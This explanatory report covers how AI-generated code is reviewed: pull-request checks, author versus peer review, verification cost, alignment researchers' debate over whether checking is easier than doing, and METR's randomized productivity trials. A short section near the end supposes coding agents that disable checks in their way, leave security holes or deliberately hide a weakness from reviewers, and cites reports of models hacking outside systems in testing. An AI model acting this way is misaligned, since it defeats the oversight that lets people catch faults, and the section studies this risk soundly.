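# How AI-generated code is reviewed, and how often it is accepted unchecked

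## How a code change is checked before it ships

Code review means examining a change to a computer program before it takes effect. For about fifty years, it has mostly consisted of one programmer reading another's work. AI tools now produce code faster than people can read it. In the summer of 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Among those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since, and 22% said it had become easier.

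AI-written code can be "checked" to different degrees. A change can go through several checks, by different people and machines, but a team can drop most of them.

### From request to release

Suppose an online shop adds sales tax twice to discounted orders, and a developer sets out to fix it. She writes the fix herself or describes the fault to an AI tool that writes it for her. On her own machine, she runs tests, which are small programs that feed the code known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Ideally, she also reads the changes. Then she opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes that others can check before it joins the shared code. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, a PR on that widely used code-hosting site contains a description, a discussion, the results of automated checks and a "diff", which shows exactly which lines the change adds and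 removes.

The project's automated tests now run again, on a server where everyone can see the result. A colleague reads the diff and comments on particular lines. The developer replies to the comments or revises the code, and the colleague approves the change. Someone then merges the PR, which adds its changes to the shared code, and the fix reaches customers in the shop's next release. If it breaks refunds, the team can revert it. A revert is a new PR that undoes the merged one, according to GitHub's *Reverting a pull request*.

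Few of these steps are compulsory, so a change can go through a PR without being reviewed or tested. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes required approvals and required tests as separate, optional settings, which administrators can bypass unless the project prevents this too. A required test counts as satisfied even when its status is "skipped". An approval still counts after the author adds new code, unless the project has chosen to cancel stale approvals. Projects can also require a PR for every change without requiring a review, an option that GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (2021) introduced for teams that wanted only the tracking and the tests.

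### Two human checks, one of them invisible

The author check is the developer's own reading and testing of a change, and peer review is a colleague's reading of it. The two are easy to confuse, and many statistics about "unreviewed AI code" cover only one of them.

A change can get a peer review without an author check, or the reverse. One reviewer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed described asking authors about odd choices and getting the answer "AI just did this and I left it like that." In that case, the peer review took place but the author check did not. This seems to be getting more common. In the survey, 49% said they now more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often. A programmer working alone, on the other hand, may read every line carefully and merge without a second reader. A count of PRs without review would list that code as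 unchecked.

Some projects' rules distinguish the author's own check from peer review. LLVM, an open-source project that builds compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions), lets contributors use any AI tool but requires them to read and review all the generated code before asking anyone else to review it. The contributor remains the author and must be able to answer questions about the work. LLVM cannot see whether contributors read the code, because their own check leaves almost no trace, unlike peer review, which leaves names, times and comments on the pull request.

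In this report, a substantive review is a human review with at least one written comment, and a silent approval is a human approval with none. A reviewer who approves silently may still have read the change. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) covers about nine million reviewed changes at Google from 2014 to 2016, well before AI coding tools. Most had a single reviewer and no comment beyond the permission to go ahead. The median change was 24 lines long, and a colleague can read 24 lines properly and have nothing to add. Any rate of silent approval for AI-written code therefore means little without a comparable rate for human-written code of similar size.

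The record can also omit checks that took place. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) examines pull requests that one AI system wrote and another reviewed, and notes that people may also have reviewed them without appearing in the data.

### What peer review is for

Peer review descends from the code inspection, a much heavier procedure that Michael Fagan of IBM described in 1976. An inspection consisted of planning, an overview, individual preparation, a meeting, rework and follow-up. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes its fixed roles, written checklists and explicit criteria for when code could enter and leave an inspection. Inspection found 82% of all the defects ever discovered in the product Fagan studied, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020).

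It was also slow, since everyone had to be in one room. Open-source contributors were scattered, so they emailed proposed changes to each other instead. Companies then built tools that let reviewers comment on the diff whenever they have time. The pull request is the best-known form of this lighter practice, which lets a team review every change it makes. At Google, the median review took under four hours from start to finish. But the 82% figure comes from prepared readers following a checklist in a meeting, so it can't be assumed to hold for a colleague looking over a diff in a browser.

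It is hard to say how much less the lighter form catches, but the content of reviews gives a hint. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird asked 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft in 2012 why they reviewed code. Finding defects was the top reason for 44%, and improving the code's readability and consistency was the top reason for 39%. Bacchelli and Bird then sorted 570 review comments by subject. The largest group, 29%, proposed improvements to code that already worked, followed by questions and answers about what the change was doing. Only 14% concerned defects, most of them minor logic errors.

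*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents should replace human inspection, relies on findings of this kind, including a conclusion by other Microsoft researchers that reviews there "do not find bugs" of the deep sort. However, comment counts are a weak measure of a review's value. One comment that prevents a data leak is worth more than many about variable names. Programmers may also write more carefully when they know a colleague will read their code, and comment counts miss this effect. One manager in the Microsoft study thought the discipline of explaining one's code mattered more than the result.

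The other purposes of review have little to do with bugs. Reviewers learn parts of the program that they did not write, so the knowledge is not lost when one employee leaves. Managers at Microsoft also wanted to ensure that nobody could change the product in secret. Review spreads responsibility, because a second person has agreed to the change, and it holds many authors to one design. At Google, an early employee who introduced the practice told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand. An automated reviewer might take over the search for defects without serving these other purposes.

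### What a person sees and approves

AI coding tools have come in three overlapping generations. With each one, users have approved larger pieces at a time and seen less of how the work was produced.

Autocomplete, the first kind of AI coding tool, proposes the next few words or lines in grey, and the developer presses a key to keep them. Each approval covers very little code, in a file the developer is already working on, so the developer can hardly avoid reading some of it.

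A coding agent is an AI system that plans, edits and runs code over many steps. When it is used interactively, the developer types a request and watches as the agent reads the project, edits several files and runs commands. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, describes developers at this stage as still reviewing and testing the output. They can now approve the plan, particular commands and the finished diff separately. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's own coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of proposed plans. Anthropic published these numbers to promote an automatic check that replaces the prompts. Since August 2026, that check has been the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Permission prompts are for deciding whether a command is safe to run, so approving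 them all doesn't mean a user has judged whether the code is right. Users who have switched the prompts off may still read the whole diff at the end.

A developer hands a task to an autonomous agent, which works out of sight on its own virtual machine, sometimes for hours, and returns a finished PR. Michael Truell of Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, wrote in early 2026 that such agents already created 35% of the PRs that Cursor itself merged. He writes in *The third era of AI software development* that the agent hands back logs, video recordings and live previews "rather than diffs". If that catches on, an author check may consist of watching a video of the shop's checkout page working correctly. This catches some faults better than reading the code does, but it covers only what the video shows. Practitioners call it vibe coding when a developer goes further and accepts code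 without reading it at all.

According to Truell's figures, Cursor had about 2.5 autocomplete users for every agent user in March 2025. Roughly a year later, it had two agent users for every autocomplete user. These figures cover only one company's customers, who are probably keener on new tools than most programmers.

When an autonomous agent writes a change, it is unclear who counts as the author. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a project requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot, GitHub's own agent, for the work does not count towards the required number. In effect, the rule treats that person's review as the author's own check and requires someone else to do the peer review. It does not protect projects that require no approvals. GitHub also holds back a project's automated workflows, including tests, until a person clicks to allow them, because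 they may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) gave administrators the option to remove this step because waiting for it slowed the work down.

### Verification cost

Establishing that a code change is acceptable takes human time and attention, plus computing. This verification work includes the author's reading, the test runs, the reviewer's reading and every round of questions between the two, but not writing the code. AI tools have enormously reduced the work of writing code, but verification won't necessarily take less work as a result, even though running tests makes part of the checking easier in software than in most kinds of work.

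The effort of reviewing a change depends on more than its length. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of respondents said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, because the reviewer must first work out what the surrounding code is for. Trust in the author also matters. One reviewer told Newman and colleagues that he used to read less rigorously when he knew the author wrote reliable code, but that he now has to review every PR as if an intern had written it. An author who skips the author check saves an hour but may add more than that to the review, because the reviewer has to look for intentions that the author never had. LLVM's policy defines a contribution as "extractive" when reviewing and merging it takes more effort from the project than the contribution is worth.

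In a hypothetical team, six developers submit a total of 60 PRs a week, and each PR takes a colleague half an hour to review. That comes to 30 hours a week, or five per person. This load is plausible, since Google's logs from 2016 showed an average of 3.2 hours, and the median respondent in the survey by Newman and colleagues reported six to ten. If the team adopts coding agents and submits 180 PRs a week of the same size and difficulty, but its reviewing time stays at 30 hours, it has five options.

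- Let the PRs queue. The team still reviews 60 a week, so 120 more pile up every week. After a month 480 are waiting, which is eight weeks of reading, and many will no longer fit the code that has changed around them.
- Add reviewers. The work now needs 90 hours, so either everyone reviews for 15 hours a week or the team finds twelve more people at five hours each. The newcomers will be slow at first because they do not know the code, and if they use agents as well they add to the pile.
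- Read less. Each PR gets ten minutes, or every third one gets a full review and a colleague approves the rest unread.
- Automate. Better tests and AI reviewers would have to remove two-thirds of the human time per PR, after deducting the time people spend judging the tools' comments.
- Write less, by capping the number of PRs, and give up part of the gain that the agents brought.

Someone has to decide to hire reviewers, automate reviews or cap the number of changes, and a queue of changes waiting for review is easy to notice. But reviewers can gradually start reading less when they are tired, without anyone deciding that they should, and an approval after ten minutes looks the same in the record as one after thirty.

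Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that in one year at Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% and the lines of code per change by 106%. If both figures cover roughly the same changes, each developer was submitting about three times as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period, so at least some of the additional code was left waiting for review.

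No single kind of evidence can establish how often teams choose each of these options and what results. Randomized trials can show what effects AI tools cause, but usually for a modest number of developers and with models that have since been replaced by better ones. In grading experiments, researchers know which code is faulty, so they can measure whether tests and readers catch it, though conditions may be calmer than on a working day. Vendors' usage data cover enormous numbers of decisions to keep a suggestion, but don't show whether the developer read it. Company records can follow the same teams before and after they adopt AI, but findings from one company may not hold at another. Public repositories hold the merges, comments and reverts of many thousands of projects, but don't record what an author read in private. Surveys can cover private reading, though they depend on developers'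 memory and candour. Cases in which nobody read the code at all can prove that such software ships and sometimes fails, but not how often.

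## Why software should be the easiest AI work to check

A team that receives more AI-written pull requests than it can read can still try out the code many times in a few hours. Few other recipients of AI work can count on this; a hospital, for example, can't test an AI-written treatment plan that way. This makes software a useful test of whether people can keep checking what AI systems produce. The best-case argument that software should be the easiest AI work to check has five premises.

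1. Code runs at once. A developer knows within minutes whether the corrected checkout charges the right tax.
2. Tests are cheap and repeatable. Once someone has written a test, a server can run it on every later change for almost nothing.
3. A change is visible line by line. The diff shows everything that the AI added or removed, whereas nobody can see everything that a new drug does to a body.
4. Mistakes are reversible. A team can revert a bad change and carry on with yesterday's code.
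5. Trained reviewers and records already exist. Programmers have read each other's work for decades, and their tools log who approved what.

If checking falls behind even in software, the argument goes, it will probably fall further behind in law, medicine or policy, where people lack some or all of these advantages. But checking could still fail in those fields even if it kept pace in software.

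### Cheap checks

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, which the AI researcher Jason Wei calls asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A team of engineers needs years to write a site like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly tell whether it works. John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives an extreme case. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. When the gap is that wide, an unreliable AI is tolerable because people can throw away its wrong answers with almost no effort.

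People can also widen the gap by preparing, for example by writing tests for code, which is Wei's example. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but a good set of tests can quickly check any number of attempts. Developers can also use the tests for training, by letting a model attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that pass. Wei's "verifier's law" therefore holds that the easier it is to check the results of a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The ideal task has a right answer that everyone accepts, and checks that take seconds, run in bulk, track real quality closely and can rank one good solution above another.

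Software meets some of these conditions better than others. Tests are fast and run in bulk, but they don't always track real quality closely.

### What the tests and the diff leave out

A test covers only a case that someone thought of. Suppose the online shop's checkout has ten yes-or-no features, such as a discount code, a gift card and a foreign address. They combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and twenty tests cover about 2% of them. Most of these features don't affect each other, so well-chosen tests check more than 2% of what could go wrong. But the double tax might remain only on discounted orders that a customer pays for partly with a gift card, and someone has to think of that case and decide what the right total is. Wei's claim that checking is quick applies only to tests with "ample coverage", and writing those tests is part of the work of verification. Maintainers also reject some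 AI-written patches that pass every test. A machine-checked proof can cover all inputs at once, but only against a written statement of what the code should do, and that statement can be wrong.

Tests mostly check that a feature works when people use it as intended, but security depends on what happens when someone doesn't. A layperson can confirm that Instagram loads photos, but not that strangers can't read private messages. Heartbleed, a famous fault in the encryption library OpenSSL, came from a small change that a second programmer had reviewed. It shipped in March 2012 and became public in April 2014, when researchers announced that attackers could use it to read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. OpenSSL had otherwise worked normally in the meantime. Humans wrote and reviewed that code, so the case is no evidence about AI, but it shows how late a security fault can surface.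 Poor structure also surfaces late, because tangled code causes no trouble until someone has to change it months after the merge.

The damage from Heartbleed was also only partly reversible. The repair took a few lines, but website owners had to replace their keys, and nobody could take back what attackers might already have copied. Reverting a change restores only the code. If a change deletes every customer's address from the shop's database, reverting it doesn't bring the addresses back, though a recent, working backup may. Teams can limit such damage by trying a change on a copy of the data or releasing it to a few customers first. These precautions make many mistakes easier to correct, including most tax errors, which the shop can refund, but they help much less with leaked data.

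The diff shows every changed line, but a reviewer also has to work out what the lines are for. Wei lists some data-processing programs among the tasks that take as long to check as to do, because following someone else's code is as much work as writing one's own. Reviewers can normally ask the author, but the survey by Newman and colleagues found that reviewers now more often meet authors who cannot explain their changes. The diff also doesn't show lines that should have been added but weren't, such as a check that a customer is allowed to see an order. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to know what the change was meant to achieve and what could go wrong with it.

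The number of trained reviewers and their reading speed suit the pace at which people write code. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher who has argued for replacing human code inspection, says human review works because no developer can produce ten thousand meaningful lines a day, so a colleague can keep up. Coding agents remove that limit, and their mistakes tend to look plausible, which makes them harder to spot. Monperrus concludes that the only stable arrangement is for AI to do the reviewing as well. That doesn't follow from the agents' speed alone, since a team could also cap the number of changes it accepts. But an existing staff of reviewers is clearly a smaller advantage than it was when people typed all the code.

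### Is checking really easier than doing?

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued for years about whether checking work is generally easier than producing it. Some hope to hand much of their own research to AI, which helps only if people can tell good research from bad. Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), wrote that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Jan Leike argues similarly in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. Leike acknowledges exceptions.

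In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, draws the opposite lesson from shopping. He argues that most of the goods in an ordinary house are bad in ways the buyer never noticed. A badly placed chair and screen, for instance, can give someone a sore neck long before they work out why. Since these faults don't affect what people buy, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth accepts that many properties are easy to check. But he argues that people can't safely leave an AI system's alignment to AI if even one of the properties they need to survive that system is hard to check.

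One commenter on Wentworth's post objected that Wentworth had argued only against "checking is easy", not against "checking is easier than doing". The objection is fair, but AI coding tools make it matter more whether checking is easy. Suppose a programmer takes four hours to write a change and a colleague takes half an hour to check it. Checking takes an eighth as long as writing, as Christiano would expect. If an agent writes the same change in five minutes, the check still takes half an hour, which is now six times as long as the writing. Checking can therefore become the bottleneck even if it is easier than writing.

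The two men had already disagreed in 2022, in the comments on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wentworth objected that selecting AI work for looking good to a reviewer also selects for work that fools the reviewer. Christiano granted that fooling people is "obviously easier" than doing good work in a short evaluation, but he thought that in a long one, with well-informed critics pointing out holes, doing the work well rapidly becomes easier. Both were arguing from intuition about research proposals, so this is weak evidence about code. But if Christiano was right, a team that cuts its reviews from thirty minutes to ten moves towards conditions in which code that only looks right is easier to produce than correct code.

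Leike pointed out in the same discussion that reviewers can tolerate rejecting good work, since an AI can always produce more, but must avoid accepting bad work. He doubted that people could manage this unaided, but was fairly optimistic about people with AI assistance. The equivalent in software would be to send back any pull request that is too tangled to follow. Redoing one used to take a colleague's afternoon and strain their goodwill, but an agent can do it with a few minutes of computing.

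### "Cannot be checked" and "is not checked"

A reviewer who approves 24 lines without opening the file has skipped an easy check. Another reviewer might spend a week on a 50,000-line change and still be unable to say whether it is safe. Both changes reach customers without anyone having established that they are acceptable, but they need different remedies. Rules, deadlines and incentives can deal with neglect. If nobody can check the work with reasonable effort, people need better methods or should ask for smaller changes. Many real cases lie in between, where a team could check the work but isn't willing to put in the effort required.

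Most data on review practice concern what people do, so the share of code merged without a recorded review can't show whether Wentworth is right about the limits of checking. When the share is high, checks might still have worked if people had done them, and when it is low, reviewers may still have read everything and missed the one fault that matters. Experiments are better evidence of what people can do, if they give skilled reviewers enough time and code with known faults.

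Work without an automatic test may still be checkable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first evaluations, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The experts could judge these papers even though no test suite could have graded them. Bad papers are probably the easiest to judge, though, and reviewers will have a harder job once agents write papers that are nearly good enough.

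### Would other fields do worse?

If programmers are checking AI-generated code less, they may have good reasons. A review is worthwhile when the chance of a serious fault, multiplied by the chance that the review catches it and by the loss if it gets through, is greater than the cost of the review. If a review costs $50, the chance of a fault is 5% and the chance of catching it is 50%, the review is worthwhile only if the fault would cost more than $2,000. It is therefore reasonable to skip review for a school fair's web page, but not for a bank's software. On this view, review is lax where mistakes do little damage, so lax review in software doesn't predict how carefully surgeons or judges, whose mistakes do serious damage, would check AI work.

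Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) partly supports this. It argues that high-stakes fields adopt AI slowly, largely because of safety. But it also describes a case where the check people relied on was poor despite the high stakes. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own validation and then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

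In software too, a programmer can make this calculation sensibly and still review too little, for two reasons. The person who skips the review often bears little of the loss, because the leaked addresses belong to the shop's customers. Teams also estimate *p* from the faults they have noticed so far, which leaves out those that take two years to surface.

The volume of AI-generated code is another reason for caution. If verifier's law holds, AI gets good at programming partly because code is easy to test, so the ease of checking helps increase the amount of code that reviewers face. In fields where AI does little useful work, reviewers have little AI output to fall behind on. A fair comparison would be with a field where AI produces as much of the work as it does in software, and few fields have reached that point.

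Checking can fall behind in a different way in other fields. Kapoor and colleagues discuss drug development, where AI may speed up discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. A company can't skip the trials, so extra drug candidates would wait in a queue, but most software teams are free to merge code without a review. Software may have the easiest checks and also the fewest compulsory ones, so other fields could be slower than software without being more careless.

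### Useful systems with hidden faults

The argument matters for AI risk because people decide whether to deploy an AI system largely on whether its work seems good. Although Christiano was confident in checking, he expected that companies could build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so that "reality won't 'force us' to solve alignment until it's too late." Coding agents are a good example. If an agent's code runs, passes the tests and pleases customers, a company has a strong commercial reason to use it more widely. A tendency to leave security holes, or to disable a check that gets in its way, might not affect sales for years.

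The faults needn't be deliberate. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) begins with ways people could fail to evaluate AI work even when the AI isn't working against them. Deliberate faults would be worse, because the agent would need to hide only one weakness well, while the reviewer has to search the whole change. But once a person or machine points to a specific weakness, others can usually confirm it by exploiting it on a test copy, which is much easier than confirming that no weakness remains.

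People can also learn about an agent by reading the code it writes. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) argues that AI systems' capabilities are growing faster than the capacity to check them. He cites disclosures that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside systems during testing. Taylor runs an AI company and earlier set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is writing about tests of the systems, but everyday code review also provides evidence about them. If nobody reads what an agent writes, its developers lose one of their better chances to notice a pattern of bad behaviour before they give it larger jobs.

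### Evidence for and against

Falling review rates alone would only weakly support the argument, because teams may be skipping changes that hardly matter. The support would be stronger if people checked changes of the same size and risk less carefully than before in software that handles payments or medical records, and if more serious faults then reached users. If skilled, unhurried reviewers missed known faults in experiments, that would suggest that extra effort isn't enough. Extending the argument to other fields would require separate evidence from a field that has a comparable amount of AI work but no easy tests, showing that checking has declined further there than in software.

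The argument would be seriously weakened if people read much less code and the number of serious faults stayed level, since tests and AI reviewers would then be catching the faults that readers used to catch. A few months without a serious fault being found wouldn't establish this, because faults can go unnoticed for much longer, as Heartbleed did. If records showed that teams skip reviewing trivial changes and use the time saved to review dangerous ones, that would suggest they are choosing sensibly. If hospitals or courts came to rely heavily on AI work while compulsory checks kept its errors low, software would have been a poor guide to those fields, even if its own reviewers were coping badly.

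## Randomized trials of developers working with AI

Developers choose whether to use AI and which tasks to use it on, so comparing users with non-users can't show how much time it saves. In a randomized trial, researchers assign AI use by chance. If the trial is large enough, a clear difference between the groups with and without AI probably comes from the AI. Most trials of AI coding tools have measured speed, but they still offer some evidence about checking, because the time a developer spends reading, testing and repairing AI-written code reduces the time saved.

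### Early trials found speedups

In 2023, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a basic web server, a program that answers requests for web pages. Those with GitHub's Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, finished 56% faster, according to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, Paradis and colleagues at Google found a 21% speedup from AI on a set coding task.

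Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Less experienced developers gained more. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026).

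### METR's 2025 trial

For a trial run by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, mostly tasks of up to two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could still work without it, but most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models in early 2025. METR paid them $150 an hour and asked them to record their screens. They submitted the finished work to their projects as pull requests, which another developer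 usually reviewed.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. On a simple comparison of averages, the tasks with AI took 34% longer. But they also seem to have been slightly harder, since the developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted this equation:

log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + ε

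*T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. Because the equation includes *F*, β compares tasks with the same forecast, and e^β − 1 converts the difference into a percentage. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, according to METR (2026). This is good evidence that AI didn't make these developers much faster, but weak evidence about how much it slowed them down. The developers timed themselves, which could have biased the result. However, when Becker and colleagues used the length of the screen recordings instead, the estimate for the same tasks only rose from 24% to 25%.

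### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. By the trial's estimate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 minutes with it, rather than the 80 the developers believed. Before the results were in, Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, who predicted even larger savings, averaging 39% and 38% respectively.

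The developers were reasonably good at estimating how long tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time. They could tell where AI would be more or less useful, but they overestimated its usefulness overall.

One participant's account suggests why this is hard to notice. He is the only active maintainer of jsdom, which imitates much of a web browser in about a million lines of code. Getting an agent to produce dozens of similar tests felt like a game, and he enjoyed it more than writing them himself, but he doubted it was faster. One batch of tests took him 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of the hour he had forecast. He also misjudged tasks he did without AI, so this one case is weak evidence. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and some of them may have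 valued the ease more than the speed.

This gap makes later, much larger claims hard to interpret. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because people now do quick jobs that they wouldn't have bothered with before. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR didn't time the respondents, and AI had improved a great deal in a year, so the typical answer may still be right.

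### How the developers checked the AI's code

The developers in the 2025 trial kept less than 44% of what the AI generated in Cursor. When they rejected something, they either tried another prompt or gave up. One developer wasted at least an hour on AI attempts before undoing everything and writing the change himself.

In the exit survey, 75% of the developers said they typically read every line of the AI code they used. The other options were skimming it or only checking that it gave the right results. All of them had to modify AI code, and 56% often made major changes. The same developers had misjudged their own speed, but it is easier to know whether you read the code than how long a task would have taken without AI. A bigger problem is that they were an unusually careful group, and developers with a deadline probably read less. They worked on projects with strict standards, earned the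 same hourly rate however long they took, and knew that METR might watch the recordings.

Becker and colleagues also labelled what the developers were doing in 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI allowed. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of the time, and waiting for it took 4%. On a 119-minute task, 9% is about 11 minutes. If the developers had skipped that work and nothing else had changed, the task would have taken about 108 minutes, still longer than the 100 minutes without AI. Reviewing and cleaning up the output therefore don't seem to account for the whole slowdown. But the 9% excludes testing and debugging, which were labelled separately, so the developers' full check of the code took longer.

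After a reviewer responded, developers spent an average of another 15 minutes on a task if they had been allowed AI and another 9 if they hadn't. That difference could easily be chance, and Becker and colleagues saw no obvious difference in the quality of the pull requests. The 19% slowdown excludes reviewers' time, because METR asked the developers to record only their own active work. If colleagues took longer to read AI-assisted pull requests, AI added more to the project's total working time than the trial shows.

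### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues looked into 20 possible causes and found some support for five. The developers were optimistic about AI, which would explain why they kept using it when they were free to stop. They also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI's output was often unreliable. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, for example that an odd-looking line has to stay because older data depends on it.

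The evidence for these causes comes mostly from interviews and small subgroups. The developers slowed down more on kinds of tasks they had often done before. Some found AI very useful on unfamiliar tasks. One who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares changes) thought AI had saved him three hours.

The jsdom maintainer's experience fits several of the five. The agent didn't follow his project's conventions for tests, although neighbouring folders had many examples, so he had to keep checking its work and revising his prompt. Another model kept adding a constant that doesn't exist in the web standard he was implementing. He thinks the lapses in style wouldn't have mattered much on a small new project.

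Inexperience with Cursor doesn't clearly explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they slowed down about as much as the rest, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours of practice was faster with AI. It may take that long to become good at using these tools, but one person's results aren't enough to show this.

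The developers may also have done more work on the tasks with AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code on these tasks for each hour the work was forecast to take, though this too could be chance. The extra lines might be useful features and tests, or the AI might have used more code to do the same thing. Developers who said their tasks had grown with AI slowed down less than the others, which is some evidence against extra work being the cause of the slowdown.

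### Why the trials disagree

The four trials differed in the work they set and in what they counted.

| Trial | Work | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A basic web server, written from scratch | Time | 56% faster |
| Paradis and colleagues | A set coding task at Google | Time | 21% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work at three companies | Number of pull requests | 26% more |
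| Becker and colleagues | Real tasks in large, familiar projects | Time | 19% longer |

Peng's and Cui's participants had weaker models than METR's developers, so a worse AI doesn't explain why METR's developers did worse. Paradis and colleagues don't say which model their participants used.

The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. The web server was small and self-contained, and it resembled code that the AI had probably seen many times in training. The programmers could see the automatic tests that the server had to pass, so checking the AI's work meant little more than running them. METR's developers had to satisfy the standards of an old project, many of them unwritten, and they were finished only when the change was ready to merge.

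The developers' experience also matters. Cui and colleagues found the largest gains among less experienced staff, whereas all of METR's developers were experts on their own projects. The number of pull requests can also rise without more work getting done if people split their work into smaller pieces. METR ruled this out by defining the tasks before the coin flip.

The results are therefore compatible, since AI could save a newcomer hours on a new program and slow down a maintainer working on an old one. But no trial varied the task, the codebase and the developer's experience separately, so the trials can't show how much each contributed to the difference.

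### METR's second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Ten developers from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider even these estimates unreliable, and explain why in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

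More developers than before refused to take part, because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. One who did join compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers had less reason to take part. The trial therefore probably missed many of the developers who expected the most from AI.

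Between 30% and 50% of participants said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out tasks that AI speeds up lowers the measured saving. For example, if a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, it cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 12 hours with AI and 14 without, and the measured saving is only 14%.

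Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR judged this a smaller problem than the missing people and tasks, but it will get worse if more developers run several agents at once.

METR concludes that the results probably understate how much AI helps, and that developers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before. It bases this partly on conversations with the participants, which are weak evidence because the first group had judged its own speed so badly. Reluctance to give up AI is also weak evidence, since most of the first group kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down. The returning developers' results are more persuasive. The original 16 had taken 19% longer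 with AI, and the ten who came back took 18% less time, even though withheld tasks probably hid some of the gain. But those ten may not be typical of the 16, and the intervals for the two results still overlap slightly.

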